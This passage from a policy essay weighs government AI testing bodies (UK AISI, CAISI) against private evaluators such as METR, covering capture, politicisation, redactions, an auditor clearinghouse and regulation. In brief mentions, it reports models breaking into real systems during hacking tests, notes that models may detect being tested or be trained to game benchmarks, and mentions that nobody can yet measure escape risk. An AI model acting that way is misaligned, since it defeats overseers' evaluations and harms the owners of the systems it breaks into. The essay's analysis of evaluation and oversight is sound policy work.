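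Capture does the most damage at moderate levels of risk, where policy depends on the test result. In the worked example, which uses invented costs, a test that missed one real danger in ten was useful to a government that put the risk between about 1.4 and 53 percent. If captured testers overlooked half of the real dangers, that range would shrink to between about 2.4 and 18 percent. A government that put the risk at 30 percent and trusted those testers would expect to lose $18.7 billion, compared with $13 billion if it ignored them and imposed strict rules.

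### Expertise in the hands of whoever governs

A technical team inside a ministry serves the politicians who run it. In the United States, officials restricted CAISI's public reports in June 2026, and the White House later asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. A government could also misuse what testers learn. It could use private test results on rival companies as an excuse to punish one that had quarrelled with the president, or keep a flaw in widely used software for its spies instead of telling the people who need to repair it. There is no public evidence that either testing body has done these things, but the NSA, which decides which models the American review covers, also spies on foreign communications.

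Supporters can reply that politicians will make decisions about AI anyway, and will have less evidence without testers. Testers in different countries can also check one another. UK AISI and CAISI separately put the Chinese model GLM-5.2 about four months behind the best closed models at hacking, so a distorted result from one would have stood out. But this check is fragile, because both bodies rely on American companies for access to most of the models that matter. The White House reportedly asked those companies to withhold new models from Britain for a time in September.

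Legal independence would be a stronger protection, but it has become harder to secure in the United States. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh argue that two Supreme Court cases have limited the independence and expertise of federal agencies. In *Loper Bright*, the court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission. Garcia and Siegel Singh expect these cases to significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies.

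The replies are therefore more convincing for Britain, where the prime minister moved the institute into his own department and still published its directors' warning. But the warning supported an international agreement he was promoting, so its publication is weak evidence of how he would treat a finding that embarrassed him.

This objection matters most to people who expect AI to become extremely powerful, even if they do not expect anyone to lose control of it. They have to worry that a governing party could decide who may use the strongest models. If AI remains an ordinary product, politicised testing does less harm.

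### A test mistaken for a certificate

If a government says it has tested a model, many people will conclude that the model is safe, even if the testers examined only one danger for three weeks. The company may encourage that conclusion, and a minister under pressure after an accident may repeat it.

Reviews by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, show how much a simple verdict can leave out. In May 2026 METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but not the case for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought too small and too crudely worded to be very informative about the risk, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone,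 but agreed because later evidence, including its own evaluations, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

A newspaper could accurately report that an independent evaluator had found the risk very low, and readers would not learn that the company had failed to show that it was.

Government testers face the same difficulty because the science they need is young. Cotra points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. She also thinks companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, so an official auditor could end up approving statements that have little content.

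The usual answer is to publish the evidence, state what the testers did not examine, and decline to give a pass mark. Car testing is a useful comparison because US government researchers share their crash data with the public, as ABC News notes, and buyers can see what the researchers tested. CAISI's tests give the public no such data unless CAISI publishes reports. A car also cannot tell that it is being tested, whereas an AI model may be able to.

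Publishing the limits of a test would help other researchers and careful buyers, but it would do less for people who hear only that the government tested the model. Unjustified reassurance is worst when the real risk is high, because it leaves a serious danger in place. If the risk is low, the public may be roughly right that the model is safe, even though the test doesn't justify that belief.

### Could private evaluators do the job better?

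Private groups can pay more than governments, start work sooner and publish without a minister's consent. They can also raise money faster. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, about seven times what Congress gives CAISI in a year. Donors may be spreading that money over several years, but Congress has not made CAISI a comparable commitment.

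METR has also looked inside the companies, which pre-release tests do not do. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. In the autumn, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

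METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index that combines benchmark scores, gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent, but said this was substantially uncertain.

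This was about half a person-year of work, which would have cost roughly $240,000 at the spending per employee that IFP's estimates imply for CAISI. A government agency could easily afford that, so the main constraint was access.

The work also exposed a gap between what Anthropic told the public and what it thought privately. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version of the same document the company put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, and the company thought its estimate more likely too high than too low, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks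 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

An outside review can help even before the reviewer reaches a conclusion. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

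### What METR could not do

METR's work at Anthropic depended on terms that the company set. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

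Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed the whole review, though it made no redactions. They called the review relatively lightweight because they had seen only the company's internal version of its report.

Critics doubt that METR can restrain a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks many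 METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants. In the autumn assessment, one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

Replacing METR with a government body would not automatically solve these problems. UK AISI also hires from AI companies and can't compel a developer to provide a model either. METR has at least published a detailed estimate of how fast an American company's internal research is speeding up, and neither government has published anything similar.

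A government could do better than private testers where secrecy or legal power matters. It can give its testers classified knowledge about weapons, and a legislature can give them a right to enter. A government may also protect unreleased models better. METR, a private tester, disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, although it believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

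### A clearinghouse for auditors

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the qualities the company looks for in evaluators, including expertise and independence. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. It has given METR staff access similar to an employee's and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it still chooses who evaluates it.

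Garcia and Siegel Singh want to end that choice. They compare AI with the auditing of public companies, in which an independent board accredits the auditors under government oversight. Their proposal has four parts:

- Congress would create a federal clearinghouse that directly oversees firms that audit AI.
- The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards.
- AI companies that opted in would pay fees to finance the audits and help new auditing firms enter the market.
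- The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each job.

If a federal clearinghouse assigned auditors, an auditor who wanted more work would have to satisfy the clearinghouse rather than the developer, which would address one of the most obvious weaknesses of private evaluation. But a company that expected a bad result could decline to opt in, unless federal buyers or insurers insisted on an audit. Neutral assignment would also make little difference at first, because few organisations can do this work and their staff often know people at the companies. As a federal body, the clearinghouse could itself come under political influence, which its own designers expect to increase in federal agencies.

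The European Union has dealt with access more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that under the code of practice accompanying the EU's AI Act, developers of models that could pose systemic risks should give outside evaluators free access for testing. This makes access depend less on developers' goodwill, but it doesn't settle who pays the evaluators or what they may publish.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that public bodies should provide accountability and private experts should provide technical skill, because government cannot keep up with the technology and nobody should trust industry to assess its own work. But officials who accredit auditors also need enough technical skill to recognise a bad audit.

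The objection is therefore a good argument against a government monopoly on testing, but not against government expertise. It matters most when risk is low, because the useful questions are then about ordinary reliability, and a hospital or bank could pay a private firm to answer them. When risk is high, some of the necessary knowledge is secret, and only a government can order a company to stop.

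### Too much regulation

Optimists about AI fear that a testing agency will look for reasons to expand, and that its requests for information will become expectations and then conditions of doing business. The American review system moved somewhat in this direction in 2026. It is voluntary, but Conner already calls it a de facto licensing system, and the government has considered choosing who may use the most capable models.

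The history of nuclear power makes the fear more plausible. The United States already had a specialist nuclear regulator when the Three Mile Island accident happened, and a long halt in new reactor approvals followed. Egan and colleagues mainly blame the public's reaction for the halt, so the case isn't evidence that expert regulators caused it, though having them did not prevent it.

Britain is the best evidence that government testing need not lead to strict regulation. It has run the larger of the two institutes for three years without passing any law on frontier AI safety. Strict proposals can also arise without the influence of government testers. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed banning superintelligence and creating a new department while CAISI was short of both money and influence.

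Three years is a short time, and an agency's habits may change after a serious accident. Technical skill also makes rules easier to write and enforce, which is why Winter and Bullock want it. Someone who thinks almost any rule on AI would do harm therefore has a coherent reason to oppose a capable agency. But they have to assume that a less capable government would do nothing after an accident, and the nuclear case gives little reason to think so. The objection matters most where severe risk is very unlikely, because the rules would then impose burdens and prevent little harm.

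### Too little regulation

Pessimists see the same agencies as a way for politicians to look busy, since ministers can point to a respected institute whenever someone asks for a law. The British government has indeed described the institute's job as gathering evidence. If METR's estimate is right, waiting is also riskier than it used to be, because Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

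Companies may support expert bodies while resisting strong powers to act on what those bodies find. A draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress drew this complaint. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who thought the bill would override significant parts of state law and set an "enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems. He accepted that it also contained some good provisions. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

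If Cotra is right, research would be the first stage of regulation rather than a substitute for it. She thinks the world will probably need shared technical standards, enforced across the industry and internationally, to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But nobody can write them well without a common understanding of the present danger and of what companies are doing about it.

Her argument justifies waiting for detailed technical standards, but not for simpler rules, such as a duty to report serious incidents or give testers access, which would produce much of the evidence she wants. British MPs asked for such rules in a November 2026 report that also praised the institute's work, so expertise can strengthen the case for a law as well as delay one.

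Britain has built expertise and passed no law, which fits the pessimists' fear better than the optimists' view. But ministers give other reasons for not legislating, chiefly that one country cannot regulate foreign developers, and they might not have legislated even without an institute. The objection matters most to people who expect severe danger soon. If the danger is remote, a few years of study before legislating would do little harm.

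### Designs that would help

Supporters of government testing have several ways to make it harder to waste or misuse, but each would protect against only some of these problems.

| Design | What it would make harder | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that establishes the body | Closing or moving it on a minister's order | Leaders who ignore its findings |
| A duty to publish | Hiding results, or going easy on a company | Information that companies never hand over |
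| A fixed term for the director | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Informal pressure on the director and staff |
| Money for several years | Threats to the budget, and delays in hiring | A budget that is too small from the start |
| An independent board | Favouring a minister or a company | Board members who have their own ties to the industry |
| A legal right of access | Refusing to provide a model | Political control of the testers |

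A duty to publish conflicts with the need for secrecy, because some results would help attackers and some contain companies' trade secrets. METR's terms with Anthropic suggest a compromise. METR could not publish everything, but it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. A similar rule could require a government agency to list the released models it had tested, publish what it safely could, and say who had withheld the rest and why. Outsiders would then know whether CAISI's silence about American models was due to companies, the White House or a lack of tests.

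The House bill on CAISI includes no duty to publish and no fixed term for the director. Congress could add a term of, say, five years. After *Slaughter*, a president might challenge any limit on dismissals, so it may be safer to let the secretary remove the director but require written reasons to Congress. That rule would not have prevented Collin Burns's removal, but it might have put an official explanation on the record. It would not have applied to Chris Fall, who resigned.

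Multi-year funding would let an agency hire without waiting for each year's budget. It can also lock in a lower annual budget, as UK AISI's four-year settlement did until ministers promised more. Industry fees, which Garcia and Siegel Singh propose for their clearinghouse, would be less exposed to annual budget disputes. But an agency that depended on voluntary fees would have a reason to keep the companies happy.

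An independent board could appoint the director, hear complaints from staff and decide disputes over publication. But a board drawn from AI companies would bring back the problem of capture, and independence may make it harder for the testing body to get ministers' attention when there is an urgent test result. The scientific integrity rules in Representative Lieu's bill would be a cheaper way to protect CAISI.

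None of these designs can force a leader to act on a finding. The closest remedy is to agree on risk thresholds beforehand, as Fist and colleagues suggest for automated research. A president could still ignore a threshold, but would find it harder to claim that nobody knew what the result meant.
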